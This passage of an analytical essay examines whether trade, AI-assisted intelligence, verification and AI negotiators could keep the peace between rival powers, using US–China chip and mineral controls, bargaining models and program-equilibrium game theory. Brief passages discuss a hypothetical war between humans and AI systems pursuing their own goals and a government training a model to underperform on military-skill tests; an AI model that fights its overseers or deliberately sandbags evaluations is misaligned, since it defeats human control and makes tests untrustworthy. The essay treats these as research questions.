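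The two main theories lead to opposite conclusions about chokepoints. A country cannot easily replace a chokepoint supplier, so by Martin and colleagues' reasoning it should be reluctant to fight that supplier. But Copeland's theory requires countries to be confident that trade will continue, which is difficult when one government can close a chokepoint by decree. If two powers each control something the other needs, each can punish the other for cutting it off. Both then have a reason to keep trading, but also a reason to look for other suppliers, and the first to find them will be less restrained than its rival.

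### American chips and Chinese minerals in late 2026

The United States and China are in roughly this position. By late November 2026 the main controls stood as follows.

| Measure | Status | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| American licensing of advanced chips for Chinese companies | In force | |
| American licensing of chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 | |
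| American rule extending controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
| China's general licensing of these three minerals, and its ban on sales for American military use | In force | |

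American policy on chip exports both loosened and tightened during the year. In January the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions, published in the government's Federal Register, limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States.

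In November the department tightened the rules for computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives such companies a significant amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. (SI, for "super intelligence", is now Washington's official term for AI.) The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company, because the department thinks chips sent there might end up in China.

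The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They left the chip dispute unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Two days earlier, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

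China extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony on 24 November. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, noted that China had not abolished its controls and that the extension lasts only two months. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Suspending a ban also does not necessarily restore trade. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to a news report reproduced in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

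Under Copeland's theory, how long trade commitments last matters more than the summits. A company deciding whether to build a plant that depends on Chinese minerals needs to know about supplies over the next ten or twenty years, and neither government has promised more than a few months. Still, both have kept renewing the truce, and they have so far limited their dispute over chips and minerals to licences and tariffs. Trade may be part of the reason, but both countries also have nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had them too, and never went to war with each other even though they hardly traded.

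### Trade measures that would test the claim

The total value of trade is a poor test of whether trade keeps the peace, because it doesn't show how easily each side could manage without the other. A better test would estimate how much it would cost to replace the rival for each product, and how long it would take. AI could make replacement easier even as trade grew. The case for trade would be stronger if powers that would find each other hardest to replace had fewer armed incidents than similar pairs with easy substitutes. It would be weaker if American and Chinese forces clashed more often around Taiwan while both countries remained highly dependent on each other and expected to stay so.

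Expectations about trade have to be measured from evidence recorded before a crisis, or Copeland's theory can explain any outcome. Suitable evidence would include the length of export licences and supply contracts, and investment in plants that pay off only if trade continues for a decade. Stockpiles are harder to interpret, because a government may build them out of fear of an embargo or in preparation for war. If incidents became more common after licences shortened and stockpiles grew, that would support Copeland's theory, unless an earlier military quarrel had caused all three changes.

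A separate test of signalling would look at disputes in which a government's threat caused a visible fall in its own markets. If rivals made concessions more often after these threats than after threats that caused no such fall, and the disputes ended without force, investors' reactions probably gave rivals information that diplomats could not. The effect should be weaker for governments that shield their economies from foreign investors. If it is just as strong for them, something other than the market losses probably persuaded the other side.

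## Could AI let rivals judge each other's strength accurately?

A fall in a government's own markets can show how much it cares about a dispute, but not how well its army would fight. Rivals have to estimate military strength from spies, satellites, past wars and guesswork. AI might estimate it better, because it can go through far more images, intercepted messages and budget documents than any staff of analysts. If two rivals reached the same estimate, private information about strength would no longer lead them into war.

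### An offer to an opponent of unknown strength

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war would do 10 worth of damage to each. B is either strong, with a 40 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 20 per cent chance, and only B knows which. A strong B can expect 40 − 10 = 30 from fighting, and a weak B can expect 20 − 10 = 10.

If A offers 30, B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 70. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and A keeps 90, but a strong B fights, and A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50. If A thinks B is weak with probability 0.6, the low offer is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, which is more than the 70 A would be sure of by offering 30. So A makes the low offer, and if its estimate is right, war follows 40 per cent of the time. A knows this risk and accepts it, so war can happen without either side miscalculating. If A could see B's strength, it would offer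 10 to a weak B and 30 to a strong one, and there would be no war.

However, better but still imperfect information can make war more likely. The low offer is A's better choice whenever A thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong. If A starts with a probability of only 0.4 that B is weak, it makes the safe offer and there is no war. Suppose A then gets an AI system that judges B's strength correctly 70 per cent of the time. When the system classifies B as weak, A raises its probability to 0.61 and makes the low offer, which leads to war if B is actually strong. The table gives the chance of war in each case.

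| AI estimate | A first thinks B is weak with probability 0.6 | A first thinks B is weak with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% |
| Correct 70% of the time | 12% | 18% |
| Correct 95% of the time | 2% | 3% |
| Always correct | 0% | 0% |

A moderately accurate system therefore makes a reckless government safer and a cautious one more dangerous. The cautious government would still want it, because the 70 per cent system raises what A can expect from 70 to 72. We should not expect governments to wait until such tools are accurate enough to keep the peace.

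### Kreps's case for shared forecasts

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter for Perry World House that uncertainty about rivals is more dangerous than AI's power. She thinks the worst period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something transformative is coming but cannot tell how far a rival has got or what would provoke it. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Because a longer period of ambiguity gives countries more chances to misjudge each other, she would prefer AGI to come quickly, provided that the main governments can follow each other's progress through evidence such as test results and the amount of computing used.

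Kreps expects AGI, once it exists, to help leaders foresee the effects of their actions. It might simulate how a blockade would change politics in the blockaded country, or estimate how likely a fight between proxies is to draw in their sponsors. In her account, governments and companies would build their own systems rather than share one under the United Nations, and would agree on common assumptions, stress tests and formats so that they could compare results. Kreps thinks AI's tendency toward uniformity, which people complain about in writing and art, would be useful in a crisis because it would bring the two sides' expectations closer together.

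The bargaining theory gives this idea some support. Two sides can avoid war if they agree about the odds, even if both are wrong. If A's true chance of winning is 0.8 but both sides put it at 0.6, they will still find divisions that both prefer to fighting. But both have to accept the shared forecast, and a system that exposes B as weak could cut B's share from 30 to 10, so B has good reason to dispute the model or give it flattering data. Each side would also probably keep its best secrets out of the shared system and bargain from a private forecast that included them.

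Kreps recognises some of these problems. She describes transparency as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that opens up while its rival stays closed is at a disadvantage, and warns that AI errors could accumulate over a chain of decisions. She hopes states will open up in small, verifiable steps. Her preference for speed is also disputed. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the pace of change will itself make international crises likely. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short, but governments will have very little time to agree on shared simulations before it ends.

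### What reconnaissance satellites changed

Spy satellites are the closest past test of transparency between rival powers. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. After the first satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated in September 1961 that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers for them. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence. Satellites also gave warning of attack and let each side check the other's compliance with treaties without sending inspectors. But better knowledge did not calm the rivalry at once. American officials announced that the United States was ahead, and some historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for a weakness he could no longer hide.

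Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, examined militarised disputes with high casualties between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. These were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites, and especially when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they report that countries with satellites were less likely to suffer a major attack even after allowing for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. But for most of the period only a few countries had such satellites, and most of those also had nuclear weapons, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

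Their explanation depends on governments using spy satellites openly. A government that learns of a weakness from a secret source cannot mention it without prompting the enemy to correct it, so the secret is more useful for an attack than for bargaining. Satellites keep working even though everyone knows they are there. An attacker knows it has probably lost the advantage of surprise, and a government can show its satellite photographs to the other side and still take more the next day.

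The same distinction applies to AI. A system that counts tanks in commercial satellite images works much like the satellites, since the other side knows roughly what it can detect. A system that breaks into a rival's military network is closer to a human spy. It might reveal far more, but the rival would shut it out once they discovered it, so its owner would be tempted to act on the information before that happened. If AI helps mainly with secret espionage, the satellite evidence is a poor guide to its effects.

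Russia's invasion of Ukraine also shows that people can see armies and still misjudge how well they will fight. In January 2022 Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could not hide its build-up, and that the scale of invasion needed without surprise "could give Putin pause". He invaded the following month. They later answered in 360info that even a deterrent that generally works will sometimes fail. This is a fair defence of a statistical finding, but seeing the troops also left much unknown. Russian officials openly used the build-up to press demands on NATO, yet many observers thought Moscow was bluffing. Moscow apparently expected a quick victory, as did many Western analysts, but its columns stalled on the roads to Kyiv. Photographs could not show how well Russia would supply its vehicles or how hard Ukrainians would fight. AI could have prevented this war by providing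 information only if it had estimated both correctly and Putin had believed the estimate.

### How far prediction can go

Fearon, whose bargaining theory Kreps's argument resembles, is more doubtful about forecasts. In his own chapter for Perry World House, he argues that there are things even a superintelligence could not predict. A general can choose between plans of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, and no system can identify the choice before the order goes out. Wars also depend on a huge number of interacting events. Even if physical laws determined all of them, nobody could collect enough information to work out the result. Fearon therefore thinks AI will not be able to predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, much as it cannot predict next week's lottery numbers.

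Rivals can reach a peaceful settlement without knowing who would win a war, as long as they agree about the odds. If both believe that each side has an even chance, they can divide the prize equally. The difficulty of testing forecasts, which Fearon points out, is a more serious obstacle to agreement. We trust a forecaster's 70 per cent predictions because about 70 per cent of them have come true in the past. No such record exists for a war between major powers with advanced AI, so forecasters have to rely on simulations full of simplifying assumptions. AI might improve the simulations, but Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell whether the new forecasts were better or highly misleading.

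AI systems have a growing forecasting record on other questions. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute used its test, ForecastBench, to compare them with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI system had 0.101. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, so lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. The institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Earlier in 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a forecasting tournament run by Metaculus.

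ForecastBench includes questions about prices, temperatures and counts of violent incidents, and new answers arrive all the time. Wars between great powers are too rare to test forecasts this way. Suppose one system puts the yearly chance of such a war at 1 per cent and another puts it at 3 per cent. Fifty years of peace would favour the first estimate by less than 3 to 1. An AI that outperformed every human forecaster on ordinary questions would deserve some trust on the risk of war, but a government that disliked its answer could reasonably object that nobody had tested it on anything similar.

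Less knowledge may sometimes help keep the peace. Fearon points out that as AI makes it easier to break into military networks, commanders will be less sure their own weapons will work. When something fails in an exercise, they may not know whether a fault or an intruder caused it. If both sides share this doubt about equally, he thinks it could make both slightly less willing to start a war.

### Why states may not want to be seen

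Rivals will also try to mislead an AI that is trying to measure their strength. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed that states may create uncertainty about their strength even if they have no secrets to begin with. To see why, suppose that in the earlier example B can become strong by spending 5 on arms, and A cannot see whether it does. If A were sure that B would arm, it would offer 30, and B could collect the 30 without spending the 5. If A were sure that B would not arm, it would offer 10, and B would do better to arm and fight. The outcome is stable only if neither side can predict the other's choice. B arms half the time, A offers 30 three-quarters of the time, and war breaks out in one case in eight.

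In this example, if AI let A see B's choice, B would always arm, A would always offer 30, and there would be no war. But A would still get 70 on average and B 25, because B's extra spending on arms would use up what the two saved by not fighting. B would therefore gain nothing by helping A see its choice.

Real governments also have more than one audience. Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator in 2004 that he had left doubts about his weapons partly because he did not want Iran to see how weak Iraq was. The United States had invaded the year before to remove weapons that he no longer had. Better surveillance would encourage such a government to hide things in new ways, perhaps by building decoys, moving equipment underground or using AI to produce false radio traffic. Its rivals might then collect more information without becoming any less uncertain about its strength.

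### Inspection that exposes the inspected side

Rivals that want to be open can still endanger themselves by revealing too much. Arms races waste money that both sides could save, yet states seldom agree to limit their weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to the difficulty of letting inspectors see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger it. The paper finds this difficulty in three very different cases: Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. According to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, information collected to monitor an agreement can give the other side a military advantage by revealing other capabilities or targets.

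Suppose a treaty would save B 8 in military spending, but inspectors would learn where B's forces are, which would raise A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.75. The value of fighting to B would fall from 30 to 15, so in the next dispute A could offer B 15 less and B would still accept rather than fight. B should therefore refuse the treaty even if it intends to comply. The danger is greatest when inspection would expose nuclear forces that protect a state only as long as they can survive an attack.

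AI could help by inspecting B's bases, reporting only whether B had kept to the agreed limits, and erasing everything else it had seen. B would have to be sure that the system could not secretly send the locations to A, while A would need to know that B had not tampered with it. Proposals for AI agents that check each other's promises by reading each other's code raise the same doubt. Still, the two governments could examine one inspection system together for years before using it, which they cannot do with a human inspector's memory.

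### Is AI itself too hard to measure?

Rendall and colleagues observed that nobody can count AI the way they count missiles. Kreps adds that the important advances are in data, code and private computing clusters, which outsiders find hard to assess. Code is also easy to copy and conceal. If two powers had the same number of chips but one had found a way to train AI three times as efficiently, counting chips would make them look equally strong.

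Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory to an extreme case, a conflict between people and AI systems that have their own goals, reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Goldstein expects the two sides to have unusual difficulty agreeing on who would win. Existing tests of AI are often badly designed, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of victory. Developers do not understand well how their systems reach decisions, and the systems may behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike their training. There would also be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and weapons might affect the two sides quite differently, since a biological weapon, for instance, would not harm software.

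Goldstein accepts that when a war is hard to predict, the two sides may be uncertain in the same way and so not disagree about it. But he expects AI systems and people to analyse evidence differently, and he thinks many people will be overconfident because they cannot imagine AI as a real opponent. Either side would also find it easier to bluff because so little is known for certain about what AI can do.

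Most of these difficulties would also affect two states that relied on AI to fight for them, though both would still have human leaders and cities to lose. Each might have private test results for its own systems but only published results for its rival's. A government could keep its best model secret, or train a published one to do badly on tests of military skill. Goldstein's remedies include better tests of abilities that matter in war, research into how AI systems reach decisions, war games, and AI that interprets evidence much as people do. His evidence that the tests are poor dates from 2023 and 2024, and better tests may now exist. But a test good enough to show how an AI would fight could also show an enemy how to defeat it, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

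### Checking how rivals use their chips

Because AI software is hard to inspect, many proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on compute, the chips and data centres it needs. Kreps suggests tracking chips, auditing hardware and monitoring how much energy data centres use. Brundage agrees that states need verification but doubts that outside signals are enough, because a data centre can look the same from outside whether it is doing civilian or military work. He wants independent audits, a supply of advanced chips that depends on compliance, and perhaps a way to switch chips off remotely if a state breaks the rules. He notes that earlier arms control agreements took years of negotiation and technical preparation.

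In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a data centre has trained without revealing everything inside it. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the AI model it was training. The owner would declare its large training runs, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a random sample of chips matched those runs. If a secret run used 1 per cent of the chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This works only if inspectors know where all the chips are, so a state with a hidden stock could still cheat. The method also wouldn't show how well a trained system would fight, so it could help enforce a limit on training but wouldn't help rivals judge who would win a war.

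Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the Perry World House volume, think AI is especially ill-suited to arms control because its military and civilian versions are often functionally identical. Inspectors could not check one without seeing the secrets of the other. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies set standards that make military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to large markets. But a state that disguised a military system as a civilian one would gain the most when everyone else followed the standards, so the cartel would still need a way to catch it.

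### Signs that rivals were reaching the same estimates

The most direct test would compare two governments' assessments of the same military balance before a crisis. Governments usually keep such assessments secret for decades, but declassified ones would show whether the two sides' views moved closer together as both adopted AI. If the governments continued to disagree while each became more confident, AI would have made matters worse.

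The length of wars would also help show whether AI had prevented them by improving estimates of strength. Powell pointed out that disagreement about strength is a poor explanation for long wars, so AI that helped rivals judge strength accurately should reduce the number of short wars more than long ones. If both kinds fell equally, better estimates would probably not be the main reason for the decline.

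Governments could also produce some of the test data that Fearon finds missing. Two rivals could have their AI systems make sealed forecasts about a war between other countries, such as how much ground each army would hold after three months, and then compare the forecasts with what happened. Accurate forecasts would not prove that the systems could predict a war between the rivals themselves, but repeated failures would be a strong reason not to rely on the systems. Researchers could repeat Early and Gartzke's comparison for AI surveillance, separating countries that mainly analyse open sources from those that mainly use AI for secret espionage. If only the first group had fewer serious disputes, that would support their view that spying keeps the peace when the other side knows about it.

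## Could AI negotiators find deals and make them binding?

Rivals that agree about their relative strength still have to find a settlement that suits both, and each has to trust the other to keep it. AI could advise human negotiators, who would still make the offers and sign the treaty. It could also negotiate on a government's behalf, within limits the government set. Or AI systems could themselves be the parties, as in the conflict between people and AI that Goldstein discusses. An adviser may help a government find a better deal, but the government can break that deal as easily as any other. Software that carries out a deal might be easier to trust than a president's promise, because a rival can read the program.

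### What skill can add

When Egypt and Israel negotiated at Camp David in 1978, both had claims on the Sinai desert, which Israel had held since 1967. Egypt mainly wanted its territory back and Israel mainly wanted the Egyptian army kept at a distance, so Egypt recovered the whole peninsula and agreed to keep most of its forces away from the border. Dividing the peninsula would have disappointed both. The United States helped by giving both countries large amounts of aid.

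Suppose A and B dispute a strait and a mineral field. A values the strait at 70 and the field at 30, and B values them the other way round. If they split each equally, both get 50. If A takes the strait and B takes the field, both get 70. This second deal would even prevent the war in the earlier example where B has a hidden advantage, because it gives both sides more than they demand there.

An AI negotiator could examine thousands of packages of issues, dates and payments, and might find swaps that a human delegation would miss. No swap can benefit both sides if they value everything in the same proportions. Even a good swap would need to be enforced. Suppose country A got a strait and country B got a field. If holding the strait made A stronger, A could come back later and demand the field too.

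When neither side wants to reveal its priorities to the other, each can tell them to a mediator in confidence, and the mediator can propose a package deal. Two governments might trust an AI mediator more than a diplomat from a third country, for the same reasons that they might trust an AI inspector more than a human one. But Baliga and Sjöström's result applies to AI mediators too. They can guarantee peace when only the costs of war are secret, but not when military strength is secret.

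### A limit on any negotiator

Suppose B owns an island worth 40 to it, and A would pay up to 60. Any price in between would benefit both. But neither knows the other's figure, so B has a reason to claim the island is worth 55, and A has a reason to claim it would pay no more than 45. If both do, they miss a sale that both wanted.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that this problem has no general solution. It considered one buyer and one seller whose valuations are secret and independent of each other, when a worthwhile trade may or may not exist. No procedure that both sides join voluntarily, and that nobody else subsidises, can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. The proof covers all possible procedures, so a superintelligent mediator could not find one that does.

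The mediator could make both sides honest by charging A only the seller's figure, 40, and paying B the buyer's figure, 60. Neither could then improve its own price by lying. But the mediator would collect 40 and pay out 60, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 20.

The loss may be modest. If each side's valuation of the island is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the best available procedure allows a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 25. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales then fail, but they are the ones with the least to gain, so the procedure still achieves about 84 per cent of the total possible benefit. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the loss is never more than half of the possible gains if the seller's median valuation is below the buyer's.

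Economists have also found exceptions. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people no matter how much money they have, and showed that efficient trade is then sometimes possible. The paper also cites earlier work in which a third party covers the shortfall when the gains are large, much as American aid did after Camp David.

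The theorem is about trade, where a failed sale only leaves the island with its owner. In most disputes that could lead to war, the losses from fighting ensure that a worthwhile deal exists. The theorem matters more when nobody can be sure such a deal exists, for instance when one government may want revenge.

### How language models have negotiated so far

Researchers have mostly tested AI negotiators on shopping and legal disputes. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes 164 staged disputes about a basketball jersey bought online, with a person as the seller and a language model as the buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none.

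| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. But the AI suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators, and sellers expressed less anger, fear and sadness after its messages. Where the two sides had different priorities, it may also have helped them reach more valuable deals, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. The mediators could see what each side had said it cared about most, information that rival powers would try to conceal.

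Evidence from legal mediation is also mixed. *ProMediConv* (2026) tested language models on 972 Chinese cases and found persistent weaknesses in complex ones. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) reports success rates of 68 per cent in disputes caused by outside events such as natural disasters, and 61 per cent in disputes over legal issues. But language models played the people in those disputes, so we can infer little from the figures about how real opponents would respond.

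In commerce, the newest models almost always reach a deal. The models in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) each ran a simulated business for a year, and only 73 of their 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without an agreement. They differed more in the prices they got. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81 per cent of the bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60 per cent, while a buyer that accepted the first quote would have kept 50. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI agents and found that the leading ones nearly always closed the deal, but varied in how much they gained from it and how well they judged the other side. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts with private information. More capable models captured more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off.

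If these results carried over to diplomacy, a better negotiator would mainly change who gets what. In the original bargaining range of 50 to 75, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 would be worth about 5 points out of 100. A government that knew it had the weaker negotiator might refuse to delegate at all. Diplomacy is also harder than commerce, where a buyer who fails to agree with one supplier can find another and courts enforce the contract. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. The organisers scored how much value each agent claimed and created, what impression it made and how quickly it finished. They had no reason to score whether an agent would keep an agreement five years later, after the other side had disarmed.

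### Promises that a program can check

Suppose A and B can each attack or refrain, with the payoffs below. A's payoff comes first.

| | B refrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would each get if both refrained. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that a one-sided promise does not help. If A binds itself to refrain, B attacks and gets 4.

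Each side could instead hand the decision to a program that can read the other side's program before it acts. Suppose both submit the same program, which refrains if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise attacks. Both programs find a match and refrain, so each side gets 3. If A submits any other program, such as one that always attacks, B's program detects the difference and attacks, leaving A with at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching, so the pair is stable. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004, though *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the matching program back to work by McAfee in 1984.

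The matching program is fragile. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), it will not cooperate with a copy of itself that differs only by an irrelevant comment in the code. Programs that two governments wrote separately would never match.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used mathematical logic to design programs that cooperate with partners whose code is different, but never with one that attacks. A later program, DupocBot, attacks unless it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will refrain. Two copies of DupocBot both refrain if the limit on length is generous enough. If a short enough proof existed that both refrain, each program would find it and refrain, so what it proved would be true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of this, it is true" can also prove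 the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and both programs find it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out this theory in a form that a computer can check.

Another method needs no proofs. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a program by Caspar Oesterheld that refrains from attacking with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs simulate each other about a hundred levels deep on average, until one refrains without simulating the other. Each level above copies that choice, so both programs refrain. Oesterheld's program attacks 99 per cent of the time against a program that always attacks, so an aggressor has little to gain.

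If programs like these controlled both armies, and each side had verified them, neither side could strike first. In the earlier example, where the first-strike advantage left no division stable, the range of 50 to 75 would return. A rising power's promise is harder to make binding, because it would have to survive every later rewrite of the code.

### Revealing secrets on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the idea to private information. In their example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but the inspectors would also discover its vulnerable point.

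In the previous section's example, A offers B 10 and a strong B fights because it expects 30 from war. Suppose A could also strike B's vulnerable point at any time, costing B 25, but doesn't dare while it has to guess the location. If B opened its bases to prove its strength, A would raise its offer to 30, but it would also learn the location and could then strike, leaving B with 5.

With conditional disclosure, B's program reveals its strength and its vulnerable point only to a program that will give a strong B its 30 and will not strike. If A submits such a program, a strong B gets 30 without a war and A keeps 70, compared with the 50 it could expect from fighting. B would look weak if it refused to take part. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that devices of this kind can support any outcome that gives each side at least the minimum the others could force on it, including outcomes with no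 waste.

They call this an ideal standard and say that neither human institutions nor AI systems could meet it at the time. Showing a program to a rival may also reveal secrets stored in it. One of their solutions is for both sides to put copies of their AIs in a sealed computer, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the two programs would do. The computer erases everything if a copy tries to pass on anything else.

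### Both sides bind themselves first

Programs that can keep any bargain can also keep an unfair one. A deal that leaves B with 26 of the disputed 100 is as enforceable as one that leaves it with 49, and each side would like to determine which deal they reach by committing before the other does.

The game of Chicken shows the danger of binding commitments. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can drive straight or swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if neither does, they crash and each gets −9. If driver A visibly locks its steering wheel straight ahead first, driver B does best to swerve, so A gets 5. But B can reason the same way, and if both lock their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

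Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents that judge actions purely by their consequences could fall into this trap, because each wants to commit as soon as possible. In the bargaining model, A might bind itself to accept no less than 70 and B no less than 45. Their demands total 115, so they go to war even though the bargaining range is 25 wide. AI might shorten the time available to reconsider from weeks to seconds.

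Better verification could make things worse, because it can make threats credible as well as promises of peace. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that an aggressive commitment becomes more attractive when others can see that it is real. Today a government that threatens war over an island may be bluffing, so its rival may refuse to give in. If the government could show that its missiles would launch automatically unless it got the island, the rival would probably give in, and other governments would want the same capability.

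Some people expect very intelligent systems to avoid the problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that each side could avoid being manipulated if it committed itself before simulating the other. In April 2025 its author added that the argument had a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster. Rivals could also agree that commitments take effect only after a fixed delay, so that both could see a clash coming, but each would still want the other to withdraw.

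### Making a clash less destructive

Two sides that cannot agree who should yield may still agree to make a clash less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and leave the decision to representatives. If both representatives send troops to claim it, there is a war. The countries could instead tell them to make their claims without troops, but to value every outcome as if troops were involved. The representatives would then demand or yield as often as before, but nobody would die if both demanded the desert. Without the instruction about values, a representative who knew that a clash was harmless would demand the desert every time.

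A safe Pareto improvement is a change of this kind, which leaves every player at least as well off no matter how they would have played the original game. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) constructs one for a version of Chicken with the payoffs above. The players agree to play a substitute game and act on its result.

| A and B choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the agreement |
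|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from an option B would never choose on its own, which is to concede completely, giving A 8 and B nothing. If A dares and B swerves in the substitute game, B concedes and A pays it 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both dare, they draw lots between a crash and both swerving. The chance of a crash is 5 in 12, and the draw is worth −2 to each on average. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Both should therefore accept the agreement even if each expects the other to back down.

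A clash in this game still does harm, but *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that renegotiate when their demands are incompatible, and replace the wasteful result with one that is better for both. For rival powers, either scheme requires that the programs really control what happens after a clash. The two sides also have to choose among possible improvements, some of which favour A and others B. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on many randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made improvements available much more often, but also tended to make it harder to agree on one. Choosing an improvement is therefore another bargaining problem, though if the players fail to solve it, they still have the game they started with.

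### Who controls the weapons

These schemes all assume that the code a rival reads is the code that runs. A could show B a peaceful program and install another one the night before an attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this among the practical obstacles. They add that a neural network's commitments may be hard to read from its parameters, so AI systems from different developers may be unable to understand each other's promises unless the developers cooperate. Program equilibrium also needs each side to be able to read the other's code, which isn't possible in a pact between humans and an AI system because people have no code to show.

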